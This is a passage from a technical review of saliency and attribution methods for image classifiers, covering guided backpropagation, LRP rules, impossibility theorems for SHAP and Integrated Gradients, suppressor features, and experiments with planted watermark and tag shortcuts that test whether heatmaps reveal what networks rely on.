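A network with one input pixel shows how this can happen. Suppose it computes $3x + 1$, where $x$ runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Someone then stores the pixels on a scale from −1 to 0, so that $x' = x - 1$, and adjusts the network to compute $3x' + 4$. Every picture gets the same output as before. For a dark pixel with $x = 0.2$, the gradient is 3 in both networks. But gradient×input gives 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 in the first and 3 × (−0.8) = −2.4 in the second, so the same pixel appears to support the output in one network and count against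 it in the other.

Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a method should satisfy input invariance, meaning that its maps should respond to a transformation of the input only if the model does. A milder interpretation of the example is that both scores are correct but compare the pixels with different colors, because gradient×input in effect compares each pixel with zero, which means black on one scale and white on the other. Integrated Gradients has the same problem if its baseline stays at zero, but it gives 0.6 again if the baseline moves to −1 along with black. Sarpong and Commey trace many failures of heatmaps to unstated choices, including the baseline.

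### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Guided backpropagation also depends on a choice, namely to discard negative gradients. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out the consequence for networks with random weights. Take a network with one convolutional layer. Filter $w_i$ looks at each small patch $y_j$ of the picture, and the class score is $\sum_{i,j} V_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot y_j)$, with $V_{ij}$ the weights of the final layer. The part of the heatmap that belongs to patch $j$ is then proportional to

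$$\sum_i h(V_{ij})\, w_i\, \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y_j > 0].$$

For the ordinary gradient, $h(V) = V$. For guided backpropagation, $h(V)$ is $V$ if that is positive and zero otherwise.

Only filters that respond to the patch enter the sum, and a filter responds if it points in roughly the same direction as the patch. Suppose a patch has two pixels with the values (1, 0), and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first two respond. Suppose also that the network contains each filter twice, once with a final weight of +1 and once with −1. In the ordinary gradient, the copies cancel and the sum is (0, 0). Guided backpropagation keeps only the copies with positive weights, which gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), the patch at double strength. If we swap the +1 and −1 weights, as if asking about a different class, guided backpropagation still gives (2, 0).

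In a real random network the filters are less neatly arranged, so the ordinary gradient leaves noise instead of cancelling completely. The filters that guided backpropagation keeps still average out to the direction of the patch, and putting the patches together approximately recovers the picture. Nie and colleagues estimate that with filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colour channels, about a thousand filters are enough to do this quite accurately. Fewer filters are needed when each one is small, which is why convolutional networks are so prone to the effect. Nie and colleagues extend the argument to deeper networks and to DeconvNet, an older method that discards negative gradients but ignores which ReLUs were active. DeconvNet by itself gives noise, but it also starts to recover the picture if the network has max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small area.

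The proof assumes random weights, which a trained network doesn't have. Nie and colleagues found that in a trained VGG-16, guided backpropagation still gave nearly the same map of a tabby cat whichever class they asked about, whereas the ordinary gradient changed a great deal. But trained filters cover fewer directions than random ones, so some patches activate none of them and disappear from the map. This may be why Yona and Greenfeld's fine-tuned network left the baboon blank. The map would then show roughly which parts of the picture get through the network's filters, but not whether they count for or against a particular answer. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) gives a similar interpretation, that such maps represent the input information used in a decision and do not score the inputs. A map like that could still help someone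 find a shortcut, as long as they don't read it as an explanation of one class.

### Relevance rules that lose the later layers

Several versions of LRP fail the randomisation test for another reason, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, analysed. To avoid the huge values that the basic LRP rule can produce, a popular version called the $z^+$-rule counts only the positive contributions. Passing relevance back through one layer then means multiplying by a matrix $Z^+$ that has no negative entries, and the whole heatmap comes from a product of such matrices:

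$$r_0 = Z^+_1 Z^+_2 \cdots Z^+_n\, r_n,$$

where $r_n$ is the relevance at the output, which is where the choice of class enters.

Multiplying many non-negative matrices tends to erase the differences between their columns. Suppose every layer has two neurons and the matrix

$$Z^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If all the relevance starts at the "cat" neuron, so that $r_n = (1, 0)$, one layer turns it into (0.6, 0.4), two layers into (0.52, 0.48), and three into (0.504, 0.496). Starting from the "dog" neuron gives (0.496, 0.504) after three layers. The maps for "cat" and "dog" are now almost the same, and more layers would make them even more similar.

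Sixt and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the matrices in an infinite sequence have no negative entries and approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles, their product approaches a matrix of the form $c\,\gamma^\top$. Multiplying that matrix by any vector gives the same picture, $c$, times some number. Software rescales a heatmap before displaying it, which removes the number, except perhaps for its sign. So the later layers, which settle the network's answer, have almost no influence on the map.

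A real network has finitely many layers, so the loss is only partial. It is also slower in convolutional layers, where each position exchanges relevance only with its neighbours. Still, on VGG-16 this rule produced virtually identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same photograph.

The theorem covers the $z^+$-rule and two methods that use it, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop. Sixt and colleagues found the same loss in experiments with other methods, including the common version of LRP that gives positive contributions a weight of 2 and negative ones a weight of 1. Increasing both weights can prevent the loss, but it makes the maps noisy. The basic LRP rule is not affected, because in ReLU networks it is equivalent to gradient×input. DeepLIFT, a related method that propagates differences from a reference input, also avoids the loss, because it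 lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When the researchers removed that interaction, the loss appeared in DeepLIFT too.

Negative numbers preserve the differences between classes. If the matrix above had 2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, its columns would still sum to one, but relevance that starts at "cat" would become (2, −1) after one layer and (5, −4) after two, while "dog" would give the reverse. The maps diverge rather than converge, and the scores grow quickly, which is the instability that the $z^+$-rule was meant to avoid.

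Maps that have lost this information are unsuitable for finding out why a network answered "cat" and not "dog". The loss matters less for finding a source tag or a strip of padding, because the map can still show which marks the lower layers pass on. Lapuschkin and colleagues also confirmed their findings by editing the pictures.

### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

SHAP and Integrated Gradients don't have this defect, and people often prefer them because they provably satisfy some reasonable-sounding requirements. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two of these requirements make a method unreliable for predicting how the output would respond to a small change in a feature, which people often want to know.

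Let $\Phi_j$ be the score of feature $j$, and let $\mu$ be the baseline, which can be a single input or a whole collection, such as the training data. The first requirement is completeness. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output for the input $x$ and its average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\, f(X).$$

The second is linearity. If the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, then every feature must get the score it would get if its own function were the entire model.

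The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models includes models that behave in any way under consideration within that range and continue as straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

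Now suppose that a user wants to distinguish two kinds of behaviour near $x$. For instance, the output might be completely insensitive to the feature or it might rise with it. The user looks only at the scores and decides by any rule, possibly with some randomness. Let specificity be the probability of a correct decision for the least favourable model of the first kind, and sensitivity the same for the second kind. For every complete and linear method,

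$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip, which has a specificity and a sensitivity of one half, already reaches this limit.

The reason is easiest to see with a single feature. Take $x = 1$ and a baseline of 0. Completeness forces the score to be $f(1) - f(0)$, so it depends on the model at just two points. Model A always outputs 5, so its score is 0. Model B outputs $5 + 10(x - 1)$ for $x \geq 0.9$, and below that it follows a straight line from 4 at $x = 0.9$ to 5 at $x = 0$. Its score is also 5 − 5 = 0, although its output changes steeply around $x = 1$. Taking a score of zero to mean "the feature doesn't matter" would therefore be right for A but wrong for B. Changing B's output at $x = 0$, and adjusting the line to match, can give it any other score without changing its behaviour near $x = 1$. Linearity allows the same construction when the model has many features.

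#### How much this matters in practice

The theorem shows that for some models in the class the scores are useless for such questions, and that the scores alone don't reveal whether one's own network is among them. It doesn't show that model B resembles the networks people actually train, a question Bilodeau and colleagues addressed in two ways.

They first considered a much simpler class of functions, $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. At $x = 1$, and for a range of baselines, the sign of any complete and linear score disagrees at least a quarter of the time with the direction in which the output moves.

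Second, they trained small networks on five sets of tabular data and three sets of images, ten networks for each set. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature. In nearly all cases, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as random guessing. The input gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

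The image results are limited evidence about heatmap searches because each "feature" was a single pixel, changed by up to 10% of its range, and one pixel rarely has much effect. A person looking for a copyright tag wants to know the effect of completely removing a whole region. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments didn't test whether a clearly hot region of a SHAP map is a better guide than a single pixel.

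#### What escapes the theorem

If the model is linear, all the usual methods recover its behaviour exactly. For sufficiently small changes to the input, the gradient always correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, because that is what a gradient measures. How small the change must be depends on the model, and covering a tag is not a small change. The theorem doesn't cover methods that are not both complete and linear, such as Grad-CAM and LIME, but that doesn't make them reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues also leave open the case of conditional SHAP, which fills in missing features with values that fit the rest of the input.

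The most useful exception is to skip the scores and run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Suppose the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ when the feature moves by up to $\delta$. Bilodeau and colleagues give a test that uses $n$ runs, never raises a false alarm, and detects such an effect with probability

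$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features, reaching about 20,000 for ten pixels of a watermark. That many are needed for a guarantee that covers every possible combination of pixel values. Researchers who paste in or paint out one particular watermark need far fewer runs, since they only want to know about that change.

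*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a different result, which proof-checking software has verified. When features are collinear, meaning that they carry almost the same information, no ranking of all the features can be both faithful and stable. If two features are interchangeable, one training run may produce a model that uses the first, and another run an equally good model that uses the second. A faithful ranking must then differ between the two models, so it isn't stable. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly interchangeable. The result is a reason not to expect the same heatmap after retraining, but it is no objection to a heatmap meant to describe only one network.

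### Suppressors

Even a map that describes a model perfectly can mislead somebody who reads it as a description of the data. Suppose that a parcel service wants to know the weight $y$ of what is inside a box. It can measure the total weight $x_1 = y + d$ and the weight of an identical empty box, $x_2 = d$. People choose boxes without regard to the contents, so $d$ is independent of $y$. The perfect model is

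$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = (y + d) - d = y.$$

The weight of the empty box, $x_2$, has zero correlation with $y$ and on its own gives no information about the contents. Yet its coefficient in the model is −1, as large in magnitude as the coefficient of $x_1$. A feature like $x_2$, which is uninformative on its own but helps a model cancel noise in another feature, is called a suppressor.

For a parcel with $y = 3$ and $d = 2$, the inputs are 5 and 2. The gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. Gradient×input, Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero, and occlusion that sets a feature to zero all give scores of 5 and −2. So each of these methods gives $x_2$ a sizeable score.

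The same thing can happen in photographs. A mole's brightness in a photograph depends partly on the lighting, so a good network that estimates how dark the mole is could subtract the brightness of the skin around it. A faithful heatmap would then highlight healthy skin, and a doctor might wrongly suspect a shortcut.

#### Wrong about the data

Some people consider a heatmap that marks $x_2$ wrong, because people look at heatmaps to learn where the evidence is, and the weight of an empty box is not evidence about the contents. They want a method to count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. This requirement is sensible for a scientist looking for the part of the brain that a disease affects, since a suppressor could be a region that only picks up the scanner's noise.

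PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods that Sixt and colleagues examined, take this approach. They treat the input $h$ of each neuron as a mixture of signal and noise and replace the neuron's weights $w$ with an estimate of the signal's direction,

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[h]\,w}{w^\top \mathrm{cov}[h]\,w}.$$

In the parcel example, let $y$ and $d$ have variances $s$ and $t$. The covariance matrix has the rows $(s + t,\ t)$ and $(t,\ t)$. Multiplying it by $w = (1, -1)$ gives $(s, 0)$, and the denominator is $s$, so $a = (1, 0)$ and the suppressor gets a score of zero. This works for a single linear step. In deep networks, however, Sixt and colleagues found that both methods, like the $z^+$-rule, lose information about the later layers, so they don't explain the network faithfully either.

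#### Right about the model

On the other view, the map is right, because the model does use $x_2$. Changing the value entered for the empty box from 2 to 1 confirms this, since the model's answer rises from 3 to 4. The model would fail if the supplier started making heavier boxes and nobody updated $x_2$, and a map that left $x_2$ blank would hide this risk.

Calling $x_2$ uninformative without adding "on its own" is also misleading. If $y$ and $d$ have equal variances, the total weight alone explains half the variance in the contents, and the two measurements together explain all of it. A test of the association between one feature and the label can't detect information that two features carry only in combination.

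Bilodeau and colleagues cite work showing that conditional SHAP, which takes the relations between features into account, can give large scores to features that have no effect on the model's output. Someone using such a method to search for shortcuts could wrongly conclude that a model relies on a tag when the tag has no effect on its output.

A faithful map has to mark the suppressor, but a suppressor isn't a shortcut, because by itself it doesn't predict the label. Identifying a shortcut therefore requires checking in the data whether the cue correlates with the label, in addition to finding a highlighted region or an intervention that changes the output. This check is easy to skip when the cue looks as suspicious as a watermark, and the 2026 watermark experiment tests it.

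## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Researchers can count how many shortcuts a heatmap search misses or wrongly suggests if they plant the shortcuts themselves. Most experiments of this kind go as follows:

1. Add a cue, such as a hospital tag, to the training pictures of one class, and train a network on them.
2. Show from the network's answers that it uses the cue.
3. Train a clean network on data where the cue is absent or doesn't predict the label.
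4. Make heatmaps for both networks on the same pictures, and see whether the maps differ.

Step 2 can't use heatmaps, because the experiment is testing them. Researchers usually look for a change in performance instead. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), for instance, added coughs to recordings of happy speech. The AUC for recognising "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, so the network must have used the coughs. Other experiments measure how far performance drops when the cue no longer goes with the label.

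Step 3 is easy to leave out, but the maps mean little without it. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one network in ten relies on a tag, and that heatmaps mark the tag for 90% of those networks. If heatmaps also mark it for 80% of the networks that ignore it, a marked tag raises the probability that a network relies on it from 10% to only 11%. If they mark it for just 5% of the networks that ignore it, the probability rises to 67%. Case studies of a single suspicious network can't show which of these two rates is closer to the truth.

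### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues carried out all four steps on three tasks in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). (Adebayo also led the 2018 study that introduced the randomisation tests.) The networks sorted X-rays of hands into five stages of growth, X-rays of knees into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. The planted cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared only in images of one class, such as the pre-puberty stage in the hand X-rays.

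To confirm that a network used the cue, they took pictures that it did not assign to the cue's class $j$, added the cue, and measured how often the answer changed to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big).$$

Networks with a score above 0.85 counted as shortcut networks. A clean network had to score below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

The heatmap methods were the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. For a shortcut network given a tagged picture, the ideal map marks only the tag. The table shows the similarity between the actual maps and this ideal, measured by SSIM, where 1 means identical. The "clean" columns are for clean networks given tagged pictures.

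| Method | Hands, shortcut | Hands, clean | Knees, shortcut | Knees, clean | Dogs, shortcut | Dogs, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The paper's rule of thumb is that values between 0.5 and 0.7 indicate moderate similarity and values above 0.75 indicate high similarity. The maps of the shortcut networks therefore marked the tag fairly well, but the maps of the clean networks marked it almost as much. For the dogs, the input gradient was closer to the ideal for the clean network than for the shortcut network. The clean networks hardly responded to the tag, so the marks on it in their maps were false alarms.

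The absolute values probably make the maps look better than they are, because an ideal map is blank almost everywhere and any mostly blank map will largely match it. The gaps between shortcut and clean networks are more informative. They are largest for the hands, at up to 0.21, and close to zero for the dogs.

None of the four methods worked for the blurred background. The similarity of their maps to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.35, even though the networks demonstrably relied on the blur. Another table in the appendix lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 for blurred hand X-rays, under an abbreviation that the paper doesn't explain, so the exact figures for blur are uncertain. A blurred background covers a large area and has no edges to stand out in a map. Adebayo and colleagues cite another experiment with planted cues in which attribution methods were also ineffective for cues that people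 can't easily see.

#### When the investigator doesn't know the cue

An investigator who doesn't suspect the tag may only look at maps of untagged pictures. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues gave untagged pictures to both networks and compared the two sets of maps. If the maps look alike, the investigator would see no sign of a problem in them. The similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for three of the methods and between 0.64 and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The researchers conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown cue.

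The figures give this conclusion only limited support. By the paper's own rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.32 is weak, so most of the maps did differ between the networks. Maps from two clean networks trained from different random starting points might differ just as much, but the published comparison doesn't include such a pair. The test also treats a cue that nobody knows about as if it were absent from the images. Nobody suspected the tag on the horse pictures, but about a fifth of those pictures had it, so anyone who went through enough maps would come across it.

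A study with 200 participants tested the effect of not knowing about the cue more directly. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. They looked at the predictions of a network that classifies dog breeds, most with some kind of explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for use. Only some participants knew that the network might rely on irrelevant cues. The table gives the median ratings.

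| Explanation | Clean network, not warned | Clean network, warned | Shortcut network, not warned | Shortcut network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the warned participants with a concept test clearly rejected the shortcut network. People who saw heatmaps rated the shortcut network a point lower than the clean one, so the heatmaps helped somewhat. But a rating of 3 is neutral, and it wouldn't stop a hospital from using a defective network.

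#### Concept tests and influential pictures

The concept test in that study was TCAV, a method by Been Kim and colleagues. An investigator collects pictures that share a concept, such as a hospital tag, and finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates them from other pictures. TCAV then measures whether moving in that direction raises the score for a class. It detected the tag and the stripes in the shortcut networks and gave no false positives on the clean ones, but it had trouble detecting the blur.

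Concept tests require the investigator to think of the concept first. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only medical concepts, such as the bones radiologists examine, they found no significant difference between the shortcut network and the clean one. They also tried an automatic method that cuts pictures into segments and treats them as possible concepts. The tag became a separate segment in only 25% of the examples, and the method failed on stripes and blur.

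Influence functions estimate which training pictures had the most effect on an answer. For a tagged test picture, the shortcut network's most influential training pictures tended to have the tag too, which could reveal the shortcut to someone who noticed. But people often check such a list by seeing whether the pictures belong to the right class. The shortcut network did better on that check than the clean network, because all the tagged training pictures belonged to the same class.

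### A cue that isn't in the picture

A shortcut can also cause errors in pictures that don't contain the cue. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows, after putting a red square in the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep. On unaltered test pictures, the network often classified sheep as cows because the red square was missing. For one such error, the Grad-CAM map mainly marked the sheep, which makes it look as if the animal's appearance caused the error.

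Bacha and George therefore made heatmaps of training pictures instead. They first looked for the training pictures that mattered most to a test picture, using the score

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(\text{test}),\; \nabla_\theta L(\text{train})\big),$$

where $\nabla_\theta L$ is the direction in which the network's weights would have to change to increase its loss on a picture. If the two directions are similar, training on one picture also reduces the loss on the other. If they are opposed, it makes the other prediction worse. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training picture then gives a map of the parts responsible. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training picture was a sheep with the red square, and the map marked the square.

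The researchers tested whether these maps find pixels that matter, using CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. They kept only the 20% of pixels in a training picture with the highest values in the map, trained the network on that picture for one more step, and measured the loss on the matching test picture. The loss fell by 0.08 on average. When they kept a random 20% of the pixels instead, it rose by 0.08.

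Bacha and George also varied the strength of the shortcut. They put a coloured square on between 0% and 100% of the training pictures of dogs, then added it to test pictures of ships. As the share of marked dogs grew, the network misclassified more of these ships as dogs, and more of the hottest pixels in the maps of the training pictures fell on the square. This is good evidence that the maps track how much the network relies on the square. It doesn't show that they work better than ordinary heatmaps, because here the square was in the test picture, so an ordinary heatmap might have marked it too.

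An ordinary heatmap may sometimes highlight the place where a cue is missing. If a cue always appears in the same corner, a network may also use the empty corner as evidence. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network trained with a small white square in one corner. On pictures with the square, the hottest point of the map fell inside the square's 5 × 5 pixels for 96% of input gradient maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps. On pictures without the square, it fell in the same area for 56% of input gradient maps and 92% of Grad-CAM maps. This conflicts with the single Grad-CAM map of the sheep, so whether an empty corner lights up probably depends on the network and the task. Even when it does, an investigator would have to guess what is missing.

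### Watermarks with and without a link to the label

The false alarms on clean networks raise the possibility that heatmaps mark a tag simply because it stands out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, a preprint, tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They placed a pale, translucent logo with some text near the top of the pictures, and made three versions of the training data:

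- In the class-tied version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it.
- In the third version, no picture had it.

They trained small convolutional networks on each version and repeated everything with five random splits of the data and five random starting points. The table gives the average AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the X-ray studies.

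| Training data | Class-tied test set | Balanced test set | Test set without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-tied | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained with class-tied watermarks had clearly learned the shortcut, because their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer correlated with the label. The networks trained with balanced watermarks scored equally well in every test.

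#### What the maps marked

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five attribution methods to each network. Two of these were versions of LRP, LRP-ε (with the small constant in the denominator) and LRP-αβ (with separate positive and negative contributions). Gradient SHAP is a version of SHAP that uses gradients, and deconvolution is the DeconvNet method described earlier. They measured the relative importance of the watermark as

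$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W} |a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} |a_i|},$$

where $a_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, $W$ is the set of watermark pixels and $D$ is the number of pixels in the picture. An RIW of 2 means that a watermark pixel gets twice the importance of an average pixel. The watermark covers about 12% of the picture, so it would then hold about 24% of the total importance.

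The table shows the average RIW for pictures of dogs. The results for cats were similar.

| Method | Watermark, class-tied training | Watermark, balanced training | Watermark, never seen in training | No watermark, class-tied training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 1.11 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 | 1.11 |
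| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 | 1.15 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 | 1.00 |

The heatmaps gave the watermark roughly twice the average importance whether or not the network had learned to use it. An edge detector, which involves no network, gave it 1.58 times the average. The watermark's importance was highest for networks trained on images without watermarks, so someone using the heatmaps to search for shortcuts would be most suspicious of networks that couldn't have learned this one.

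Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in RIW each factor explains. Whether the test picture contains the watermark explains 45% to 67%, depending on the method. Whether the training was class-tied or balanced explains only 2% to 3%. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied between pictures. Clark and colleagues conclude that visual salience, such as high brightness or contrast, affects the maps much more than what the network has learned does.

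#### Inverted colours and changed brightness

To separate brightness from contrast, they repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures look the same, and the networks performed equally well. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area in the unmarked copies, regardless of how the network had been trained. Integrated Gradients did the same, except that the watermark made no visible difference for networks trained without watermarks.

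The explanation is probably that these methods depend on the baseline, as Kindermans and colleagues described. They in effect multiply a gradient by the pixel's value, and inverting the colours gives pale pixels values close to zero. All three methods share this weakness, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more importance after the inversion, as an edge detector does. The paper reports this result inconsistently for LRP-αβ, in one passage for all three kinds of training and in another only for the class-tied and never-seen kinds. LRP-αβ also showed the clearest difference between class-tied and balanced training in the first experiment, at 1.94 against 1.62.

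A second study used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the brightness of whole pictures. In the class-tied version, half of the animal pictures were darkened and half of the vehicle pictures were lightened. The AUROC of networks trained on this version fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data, a larger drop than with the watermark. Four of the five methods gave the lightness values more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of how the network was trained. Only deconvolution responded to the brightness changes solely when brightness had predicted the class in training. This is surprising because Nie and colleagues found that deconvolution gives noise or partly redraws the picture.

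### How much follows from the watermark experiment

The figure of 2% to 3% understates the effect of training because it is a share of the variation across all test pictures, half of which have no watermark. Training hardly affects the maps of those pictures, and the large difference between marked and unmarked pictures inflates the total variation. Among marked pictures alone, the published averages and standard errors imply that the difference between class-tied and balanced training explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variation, with LRP-αβ at the upper end. The maps therefore contain some information about the shortcut. But someone inspecting a single network has no balanced copy to compare it with, and would probably find the watermark suspicious at either 1.8 or 1.6 times the average.

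The experiment also tests something slightly different from faithfulness. Clark and colleagues asked whether the maps reflect the link between the watermark and the label, but a faithful map has to reflect the network's output. A watermark may affect that output even if the network was never trained on it. The AUROC of these networks fell from 0.90 without watermarks to 0.87 on the balanced test set, which suggests that the watermark affected their output, so a faithful map might well highlight it.

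The balanced networks are a better test because the watermark barely affected their performance, yet the maps still marked it. But the watermark covers part of the picture, and a network may have to use it as a suppressor to detect what is underneath. One could settle this by measuring how much removing the watermark changes the output for each picture and comparing that change with the RIW. The paired pictures would allow this, but the paper reports only the AUROCs.

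Taking absolute values may have hidden another difference. A network that has learned the shortcut should treat the watermark as evidence for "dog", while a balanced network has no reason to favour either class. A signed map could show this difference. Lapuschkin and colleagues used signed maps when they found that boats counted as evidence against "boat". In the randomisation tests, Integrated Gradients maps also changed much more when researchers kept the signs.

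The shortcut was also fairly weak. A classifier that used only the watermark would have an AUROC of 0.80 on the class-tied data, but networks could reach about 0.90 without any watermark, so it was of limited use to them. A stronger shortcut might have produced a clearer difference in the maps. The brightness study partly addresses this objection because its shortcut was much stronger, but it measured importance across colour channels, and people normally use heatmaps to find regions.

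Clark and colleagues used default settings and one type of small network, and they did not test Grad-CAM, occlusion or attention weights. Grad-CAM and occlusion don't multiply by pixel values, so the result with inverted colours may not apply to them, but they could still favour conspicuous objects for other reasons.

#### Maps that changed with the shortcut

Another watermark experiment gave a more favourable result for LRP. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained networks to tell horses from zebras, with watermarks on a different share of the training pictures for each network. It ranked twelve segments of the test pictures, including the watermark, by their average LRP scores. The watermark's rank changed between networks. Salience alone can't explain the change, because every network was tested on the same pictures, all of which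 had the watermark.

When 25% of the training pictures had watermarks, LRP gave the watermark an average rank of about 2.3, where 1 is the most important, although the shortcut changed accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. With more watermarks, the rank moved slowly to about 1.5, while the change in accuracy grew to 50 points. LRP responded to the shortcut well before it had much effect on accuracy, but the rank was a poor measure of how strongly the network relied on the shortcut. Clark and colleagues also found a small effect of training, so this result doesn't directly contradict theirs. It suggests that comparing several networks on the same pictures can reveal a difference that doesn't show in one network's map.

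*Hide and Seek* (2026) took a similar approach with explanations that score whole concepts instead of pixels. As researchers raised the rate of a planted shortcut, the importance scores of the real concepts should have fallen along with the network's accuracy on clean pictures. For the paper's own method, the correlation between these scores and accuracy was 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. None of the three versions of an older method followed the shortcut reliably on both kinds of picture. The result would be more convincing if researchers who hadn't designed the method reproduced it.

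Finding cues without a clear location may require maps of the network's internal neurons. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) planted a microscope artefact in pictures of skin lesions, timestamps in a second set of medical pictures, and a change of brightness in chest X-rays. To look for the brightness cue, it applied SpRAy to the relevance of neurons inside the network instead of the relevance of pixels.

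Planted cues can also test repairs. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) put watermarks on all the training pictures of the digit 6, tried to remove the watermarks automatically, and trained a new network on the result. In the test pictures, watermarks were equally common on every digit, so a network that still relied on them would do badly. This avoids a weakness of the repairs described earlier, whose better accuracy could have come from something unrelated to the diagnosis.

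### What remains of the horse case

Clark and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the usual account of the horse classifier, in which the LRP map marked the tag because the classifier had learned to use it. Their experiment shows that this inference isn't safe, because a conspicuous mark in the corner might have scored high even if it had appeared equally often on every kind of picture. The horse maps alone therefore can't show that the classifier relied on the tag, and the case is not good evidence that LRP generally reveals what a model has learned.

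The experiment does not undermine the finding that the horse classifier used the tag, because Lapuschkin and colleagues also confirmed that finding without relying on a heatmap. They cut the tag out of a horse picture and pasted one onto a picture of a Ferrari. Clark and colleagues discuss the heatmap and the link between tag and class, but not these edited pictures.

Some of the original heatmap evidence is also hard to explain by salience. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the horse classifier with a neural network, using images with the same tags. The network's maps didn't mark the tags and its output hardly depended on them, so the maps agreed with the edits for both models. The comparison is imperfect because the two models had different designs and needed different LRP rules. The horse classifier wasn't a neural network, so an experiment on convolutional networks doesn't directly show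 how the classifier's maps would behave with a harmless tag.

The aeroplane padding is harder to explain by salience. In pictures with a clear sky, the padding was a plain blue strip next to more blue sky, with no sharp edge and nearly the same brightness, but the neural network's heatmaps still marked exactly that strip.

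## Studies of people reading heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues at first missed the aeroplane padding even though their heatmaps marked it. Even a faithful heatmap therefore reveals a shortcut only if someone reads it correctly. Several experiments have used models with known faults to test whether people can do this, and the results range from almost complete success to no better than guessing.

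### Huskies, wolves and snow

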